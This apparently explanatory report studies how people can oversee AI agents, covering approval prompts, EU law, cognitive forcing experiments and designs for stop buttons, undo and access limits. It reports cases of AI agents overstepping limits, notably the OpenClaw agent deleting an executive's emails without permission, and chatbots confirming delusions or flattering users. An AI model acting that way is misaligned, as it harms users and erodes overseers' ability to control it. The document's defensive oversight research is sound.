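Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed delusions or supplied fabricated information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in fewer than 1% of conversations about software.

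Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential were more likely than average to get a thumbs up. Ratings fell well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or judgment, because many of those users expressed regret. But ratings stayed above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief.

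Approval therefore dropped only when people recognised the harm. This is a problem for oversight, because a person who has stopped checking an agent won't discover its mistakes. The bookkeeper might give her agent a top rating on the day it sends out the wrong payroll file, without noticing the error, and her clients can't rate it.

This evidence is limited because each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer. People who leave ratings are unusual, and these conversations were with a chatbot giving advice, not an agent running commands. Sharma and colleagues point out that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself, and that the ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

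Users' satisfaction with a reply doesn't automatically lead an AI to give more replies like it. AI companies often train models with a preference model, which scores answers roughly as people would. On 360 test prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering replies, selecting the answers that Anthropic's standard preference model scored highest didn't make such replies much more or less common.

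### The case for giving up on prompts

Defenders of convenience can make a strong case that little real oversight has been lost. In Anthropic's experiment, people approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. A company that kept approval prompts for the sake of appearances would waste its customers' time without protecting anyone. If something went wrong, it could also blame the user, who had clicked "approve".

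Demand for convenience also has limits. Few people in YouGov's poll would let AI negotiate a major purchase without review, and most of the programmers surveyed by Salerno and colleagues would keep agents out of their email. People seem to want friction where a mistake would embarrass them or cost them money. If companies respond to demand, they have a reason to keep that friction.

People who step in can make results worse. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23, where g is a measure closely related to d). The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making a decision. Combining the two tended to improve results when people were better than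 the AI to begin with, and to worsen them when the AI was better.

Those experiments used systems that are now old, and as AI improves, there are more tasks where involving a person makes the results worse. Later results are mixed. In studies by Zhu and colleagues and by Normann and colleagues, players earned less when they altered or overrode good proposals, while the question-answering teams studied by Gor and colleagues beat both the experts and the AI. The outcome depends largely on whether the person knows something the AI doesn't. A user who asks an agent to delete "old files" usually does.

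These are good reasons to abandon routine prompts but weaker reasons to abandon oversight, because most of the pooled experiments scored accuracy, and oversight also preserves people's authority to decide. An agent may correctly predict that a stern letter will get a late client to pay, but the bookkeeper may still prefer to lose the money and keep the friendship. An experiment that scored payments collected would count her veto as an error, even though she had the right to make that decision.

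Oversight also gives others someone to hold accountable. If an agent sends clients' salary details to a stranger, the clients will want an explanation from a person who knew what the agent could do and could have changed it. Oversight also protects people outside the transaction from rare, severe mistakes that an average score can hide. A supervisor who makes a thousand routine choices slightly worse but stops an agent from deleting a hospital's records may be well worth having.

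Each of these purposes requires a person who can affect the outcome, though that person need not approve every action. A supervisor who has formal authority but never catches a problem does not make third parties safer, and it is unfair to hold that supervisor responsible.

### Does the law hold the line?

If users and companies both gain from removing checks, the law is the obvious protection for everyone else. The best-known legal duty comes from Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and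 support. No law can make an overseer care, but together the two articles cover most of what Sterz and colleagues ask for.

Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone that date to 2 December 2027, and to set 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, such as lifts and toys. The 16-month delay for the listed uses is longer than auto mode took to go from an option to a default.

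Even then, it will not cover most consumer agents. Sorting someone's mail, buying their groceries and editing their code are not on the list of high-risk uses. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as users under the Act. Driver assistance falls mainly under separate rules for approving vehicles. A general-purpose agent can be covered if a company puts it to a listed use. An employer that uses one to rank job applicants, for instance, may take on the supplier's duties as well as the user's.

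Article 14 requires measures in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context, but these don't have to include approval prompts. A trained supervisor with good logs and a working stop button could satisfy the requirement while an automated reviewer checks the individual actions.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is an online lender that refuses a loan automatically. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

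This helps the applicant whom a bank's agent turns down, but it does little for a shopper whose own agent buys the wrong shoes, or for the bookkeeper's clients, since nobody made a decision about them. Because of the word "solely", companies also have a reason to add a person who signs whatever the computer proposes. European data protection authorities have said that a token gesture doesn't count and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, but it is hard to prove that someone's review is a token gesture.

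Ben Green doubts that such rules can work at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that people are generally unable to do what the policies require, such as spotting an algorithm's errors and overriding only those. He also found that by promising a human safeguard, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, while shifting the blame from the agencies and companies that chose the algorithms to the staff who operate them.

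*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, supports his first point. In an experiment, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Those with the fair AI made less gender-biased choices, though their own prejudices still affected their decisions. In interviews, professionals put their company's interests ahead of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override the AI.

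These participants had the power to refuse and, as professionals, should have known their field. But they seem to have lacked the information that would have exposed the bias and a strong enough reason to look for it. Changing the AI helped more than adding the person did. Similarly, a better automated reviewer may help more than another prompt.

A more specific law could regulate the controls themselves. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent products and identified features that regulators could require, including visible plans and ways to interrupt an agent or take over from it. Many companies already offer these features because customers like them. Feng and colleagues would still make them compulsory, so that developers don't drop them for convenience, under market pressure or because a trial version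 without them scored better. They would start with the features that customers have least reason to demand. Other software offers precedents, such as the legal requirement that marketing emails include an easy way to unsubscribe.

Rules of this kind can ensure that a person is able to step in, but not that they are paying attention. Feng and colleagues discuss a "watch mode", in which an agent works on a banking site only while its user is watching, and compare it to making Tesla drivers keep their hands on the wheel. In both cases a person can comply while thinking about something else.

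Green proposes that before a government agency relies on human oversight, it should have to show evidence that people can perform it, and the public should be able to review and reject the plan. Applied to AI agents, this would require a company that depends on approval prompts to publish what share of dangerous actions its users refuse. Anthropic has done that for Claude Code, as part of its case for removing the prompts. Users refused 13.6% of dangerous actions, which is too low to meet Green's standard.

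## Which designs keep people able to intervene?

A user can keep control of an agent by approving every action, by deciding beforehand what it may do, or by being able to reverse its actions easily afterward. An agent will usually need several of these controls, because they fail in different ways.

Two proposals describe what such designs should offer. Herrmann uses "intervenability" for a system whose interface lets people see what it is doing, change it temporarily and then let it carry on. Feng and colleagues list six interface patterns that regulators could require: visible plans and actions, controls for interrupting and taking over, a watch mode, rules written by the user, memory that the user can inspect and edit, and a display of the sandbox (the isolated environment) in which an agent runs.

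Neither paper tests whether its proposal works. Herrmann derived his framework by analysis and notes that nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind to study. Feng and colleagues catalogued features of existing products but did not measure whether those features help users catch mistakes.

### Before the task: agreeing on a plan

With plan approval, the agent shows the user its intended steps before it starts. Users have more control if they can rewrite the steps themselves than if they can only comment on them.

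A plan takes longer to read than a single approval prompt, but the user reads it only once. The best evidence for plans is indirect. When Yang and colleagues added missing limits to users' requests, coding agents stopped proposing out-of-scope actions. A plan gives the user a chance to state such limits. Someone who reads "move old newsletters to the trash" may remember to exempt the one from their children's school.

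A study by He and others of agents doing everyday tasks, cited by Pochampally and colleagues, found that people easily misjudge an agent whose plan is plausible but contains subtle errors. An agent may also learn something halfway through that makes the plan unsuitable. Approval should therefore cover only the steps listed in the plan, and the agent should have to ask again before adding one.

### Making people think before they accept

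Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they see or accept an AI's output. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgments.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared different ways of showing people an AI's suggestions, in an online experiment with 199 participants. They looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower in them. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong.

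| When the AI was wrong | AI shown immediately | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed its wrong suggestion | 64% | 48% | Not applicable |
| Picked the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

Forcing people to think first helped on questions the AI got wrong, but people without AI still did much better on them. Across all questions, AI users with and without forcing did about equally well (57% and 56% correct), and both groups beat people without AI (42%). Those who had to think first presumably did slightly worse than other AI users when the AI was right. Forcing is therefore most useful where following bad advice does more harm than ignoring good advice.

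Forcing also has a reputation for annoying people. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. But average liking differed only slightly (3.62 against 3.78 out of 5), and the difference could be due to chance. Forcing also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, it raised correct answers on the full task, choosing both what to remove and what to add, from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the rest, the rise from 3% to 6% could be due to chance.

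In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to plans. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Each task came with an AI's plan and a draft based on it, and three of the plans contained a planted mistake, such as a missing step. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step. Another considered how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

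Questioning assumptions was the most effective way to stop people accepting flawed work, and it did not make the task feel more demanding. Adding "what if" questions was no better and may have been worse, yet participants rated those questions as more helpful than questioning assumptions. The study by Buçinca and colleagues also found that people's preferences were a poor guide to which designs protected them.

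The effects were modest. People who questioned assumptions were more likely to revise their first opinion of the AI's work, but the association was weak (Cramér's V of 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1). Only 45 people completed that version, compared with 60 in the group with no exercise, so less patient people may have dropped out. But 59 people completed the version with both exercises, which is evidence against this. The AI had already written the draft when participants judged the plan, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would check a plan before an agent acts on it.

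Users may find it worthwhile to answer questions about every step before an agent reorganises ten years of mail, but it would make no sense to ask them such questions before the agent archives each message.

### Before the task: limits on access and spending

An access limit prevents an agent from taking a particular action. For example, a mail service could let an agent read and draft messages but reject any request to delete them. The limit works even when nobody is watching and the model has lost its instructions.

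Summer Yue relied on instructions to control her AI agent. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. After deleting emails, the agent reported that it had saved a rule in its memory to show a plan and get explicit approval before acting. A saved rule may last longer than one in a conversation, but the model still has to read and follow it. Under Feng and colleagues' proposal for editable memory, Yue could at least check that the rule was there. Denying the agent permission to delete mail would have prevented the deletions whether or not it followed her instructions.

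Access limits reduce what an agent can do, and users who keep running into them may remove them altogether. A sandbox can also fail without the user knowing. Feng and colleagues want products to show whether the sandbox is still working, which few do. They don't specify which measurements would be reliable, and they warn that poor ones could falsely reassure people.

Spending limits cap how much money an inattentive user can lose. They need to cover total spending as well as single orders, since an agent limited to £30 per order can still spend £300 in ten orders. Lower limits protect more money but lead to more frequent requests to raise them. Spending limits don't prevent harm that involves no spending, such as an agent sending someone's medical records to a stranger.

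Users can also set separate permissions for each kind of task. The *Tools reference* in the Claude Code Docs describes rules for which tools the agent can use and when it has to ask first. Pochampally and colleagues suggest something similar for everyday agents. An agent might always ask before sending an email, never ask before searching files, and ask once about saving files, then remember the answer.

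Their experiment suggests that people want such settings, because students wanted far more say over sending an email than over other tasks. But the researchers did not build the settings or test whether they prevent mistakes. They warn that people given too many options may choose settings that are far too loose or too strict. This has already happened with coding agents, which many users have allowed to run any Python program.

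### During the task: confirmation, progress and takeover

Confirmation works best when the agent asks for it only before actions that the user cannot undo or that other people will see. The request should show exactly what will happen, including the full text of an email, its recipients and its attachments. Of the 20 students in the OpenClaw study, 15 asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts. But each preview delays the work, and an agent can't preview a step that depends on the result of an earlier one.

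The experiments on approval prompts showed that users still approve many unwanted or dangerous actions. Confirmation also fails when the software puts an action in the wrong category. For example, accepting a calendar invitation looks like a private change to the user's diary, but it may send a message to everyone invited.

Being able to follow an AI's progress lets a user notice trouble that no single request would reveal. Moving 500 emails to the trash in five minutes may do harm, even if moving any one of them wouldn't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more visibility and control. It also improved the model's alignment, so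 it's unclear how much the added visibility helped.

Feng and colleagues point out that showing too little detail hides problems and showing too much overwhelms people. They also warn that an agent's stated reasoning may not match what drives its behaviour. A progress display should therefore draw on the software's record of completed actions, not only on the agent's description of them. Long and colleagues found that even a good display may not make users feel better able to redirect an agent.

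Once users notice a problem, they need a response that fits it. Herrmann ranks interventions on six levels by how much planning they require. The examples in the last column apply his levels to a mail agent.

| Level | What the user does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Pauses the system or rejects a result | Holds all replies until a meeting ends |
| 2 | Takes over or changes one result | Rewrites a reply |
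| 3 | Changes a rule for the current case | Marks one client's messages as urgent today |
| 4 | Changes a rule to see what happens | Loosens the spam filter for an afternoon |
| 5 | Sets a temporary rule for future cases | Blocks orders from a shop until it pays a refund |
| 6 | Adjusts several linked processes | Pauses deliveries and redirects mail while moving house |

Herrmann defines interventions as temporary. In his example, lorry drivers switch off an automatic braking system because it brakes unnecessarily when cars join the motorway, then forget to turn it back on. He would give them a button that suspends the system briefly and restores it automatically. If drivers press the button at every junction, someone should change the system permanently. Similarly, a user who corrects the same mistake every week needs a new rule, and the software could suggest one.

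A user who takes over from an agent also needs the work in a usable state. If an agent has filled in half a hotel booking, it should leave the form open, show which details it entered and stop editing while the user types. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists smooth handoffs as an open question for developers.

### What a stop button has to do

Yue later told her agent that she couldn't stop it until she had killed all its processes on the host computer. The software that runs an agent should enforce a stop command, rather than rely on the model to read and follow it. The user should be able to trigger the stop from any device they normally carry.

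The damage done before a stop depends on how fast the agent works:

Extra actions = rate × (time to notice + time to reach the control + time for the stop to take effect)

Suppose an agent wrongly trashes two emails a second. Its owner takes 60 seconds to notice and 85 to reach the computer, and the software takes another 5 to halt, so the agent trashes 300 emails before it stops. A button on the owner's phone that takes 5 seconds to reach would reduce the total to 140. Limiting the agent to ten emails a minute would reduce the total to 25, even without the button. But at that speed, the agent would need more than eight hours to clear 5,000 old messages.

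When a user presses the stop button, the software has to stop the model, cancel queued actions, halt any other agents the model started, and suspend their access to accounts. Otherwise a scheduled payment could still go out an hour later.

Actions already under way are harder to deal with. Feng and colleagues ask whether an agent should abort immediately or finish its current step, and how it should reverse recent work after a person takes over. The answer depends on the action. An agent halfway through a long draft can abort immediately. An agent moving database records should finish the current batch or undo it. If an agent has just submitted a payment, the software should check with the bank before anyone tries again, because the payment may have gone through.

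The user then needs a short account of what the agent completed, what the software cancelled and what remains uncertain. Herrmann also asks that everyone affected be able to see when an intervention begins and ends. A colleague who doesn't know the agent is paused might wait all day for a reply.

Herrmann's automatic resumption suits a lorry's braking system because the lorry is safer with the system on. It would be dangerous for an agent that is deleting the wrong files, because that agent is safer off. A mail agent could have both a pause that ends by itself and a stop that lasts until the user restarts the agent. The pause should take little of the user's time because, as Herrmann notes, people avoid an emergency stop when restarting takes a lot of time.

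### After the task: undo, delay, logs and expiry

Undo lets users correct mistakes they missed earlier, and requires no effort from them unless something goes wrong. Much of Yue's mail may have been recoverable. In an exchange quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent wrote that it had "bulk-trashed and archived" hundreds of messages. Archived mail stays in the account, and mail services usually keep trashed messages for some weeks. This could partly explain why accounts of the damage differ, although an agent's description of its own mistake is weak evidence.

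A useful undo reverses a whole group of actions at once. Restoring 300 emails one at a time, at five seconds each, would take 25 minutes, and the user would first have to find them. The software therefore has to record where each item was before the agent moved it. Undo fails if the user notices too late or if the effects have already spread, such as when a shop has shipped an order or a client has read an email.

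Delayed execution gives people time to object. The agent prepares the action, tells the user and carries it out after a set period unless the user vetoes it, as at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Zhu and colleagues recommend these veto windows based on their trading games, but did not test the windows themselves.

Giving users time to cancel an action delays it, which matters when someone is waiting for a reply. The main weakness is that silence counts as consent, so the agent goes ahead even if the user is asleep. For more serious actions, the agent should cancel if the user doesn't answer before the time runs out, which makes the delay an ordinary confirmation request with a deadline.

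Action logs help people find mistakes and learn who was responsible, but they don't stop anything. Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, wants companies to be able to audit the whole "agent train", from the first instruction to the final result, according to Ahmed. She worries that they will otherwise blame the algorithm. Pochampally and colleagues propose a running log of every file an agent touches. They have not tested it, and expect people to ignore it if it is too detailed. A log that opens with "sent 11 emails, spent £14, moved 60 messages" would be easier to check than one that lists every page the agent opened.

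Permissions that expire stop agents from keeping access after people forget about them. A user might give an agent access to a bank card for one shopping trip, after which the software withdraws that access. But users then have to renew permissions, and renewal requests can become one more prompt that they accept without reading. It is therefore reasonable for harmless permissions to last longer than access to money or the power to delete.

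### A design for email and shopping

The table shows an invented but plausible working day for a self-employed translator who uses one agent for her email and household shopping. At noon and at five, the agent sends her a summary listing the routine replies and orders it has prepared. It sends the replies and places the orders half an hour later unless she objects.

| Action | Times a day | Reversible? | Effect on others | Required check | Interruptions a day |
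| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read, label and draft emails | 150 | Yes | None | None, but logged | 0 |
| Archive or trash emails | 60 | Yes, for 30 days | Rarely any | Automatic pause after 100 in an hour | 0 |
| Send a routine reply to a known contact | 8 | No | Recipient | Summary with time to veto | 2, for both summaries |
| Reorder a usual item for up to £30 | 1 | Usually, before shipping | Little | Summary with time to veto; limit of £100 a week | Included above |
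| Email a new contact or send an attachment | 3 | No | Recipient and anyone the attachment concerns | Preview and confirmation | 3 |
| Buy anything else | 0.6 | Sometimes, at a cost | Anyone who shares the budget | Confirmation showing price and return terms | 0.6 |
| Permanently delete mail or change passwords | 0 | No | Possibly many people | No access | 0 |

This design interrupts her about six times a day and takes about two minutes of her time, if each confirmation takes 20 seconds and each summary item takes five. If the agent had to ask before every action except reading, labelling and drafting, it would ask about 73 times a day, which would take her 12 minutes at ten seconds per prompt.

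The software should sort the agent's actions by facts it can check, such as whether an email has an attachment or an order costs more than £30. If the agent decides which emails are important, its mistakes will also affect which emails the user sees.

If the agent lost her instructions, as Yue's did, it could move 100 emails before the software paused it, and she could restore them all. When she wants to clear 5,000 old messages, she can approve a plan to do so and lift the hourly limit until that evening.

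The design is weakest at handling routine replies. The agent could put one client's confidential information in an email to another client, and she might miss it when skimming the summary. An automated reviewer could check the waiting replies, but she may prefer to confirm every email herself, which would bring the total to about 14 interruptions a day. Some people would gladly accept this, given how strongly the students objected to an email sent without review.

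Nobody has tested this combination, and the simulated day of email, travel and shopping showed that fewer prompts do not guarantee better answers. But the design also has access limits and undo, which still work when she is not paying attention.

### Measuring whether users can intervene

Companies often ask users whether they feel in control. The experiments on cognitive forcing are a reason to measure what users can do instead.

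| Measure | How to test it | What could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of planted errors caught | Show a wrong recipient or price in a request, without carrying it out | A user who refuses everything scores 100%, so count refusals of safe actions too |
| Time to stop | Ask a user who is away from the computer to halt the agent | Queued actions may continue, so time it until the last one ends |
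| Time to undo, and share undone | Ask the user to restore 100 moved emails and cancel an order | A file may return without its folder or sharing settings |
| Knowledge of the agent's work | Ask what it has done and what it will do next | A user may repeat the agent's own summary, so compare answers with the log |

These measures can be combined. Suppose users catch 60% of planted errors in purchases before the order goes through. They notice half of the rest in time and can fully reverse 80% of those. That recovers another 16% (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8), so users prevent or repair 76% of the errors in total. If users also catch 60% of errors in emails before sending, the total for emails stays at 60%, because an email can't be reversed once it has reached someone. A designer would then have reason to improve the checks before an email is sent and the ways to undo a purchase.

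The tests need many planted errors. If users catch 60 out of 100, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 69%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70%, researchers would need about 360 planted errors for each design. They should spread these errors thinly over many users, because frequent errors would keep people unusually alert. They should also repeat the tests after several weeks, when users are used to the agent.

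Feng and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes and independent evaluators check whether required interface features exist and work as intended. An evaluator could do some of this without recruiting users, for instance by pressing stop while an agent has ten payments in its queue and counting how many still go out. Testing whether people would press the button in time requires participants who are busy with something else.
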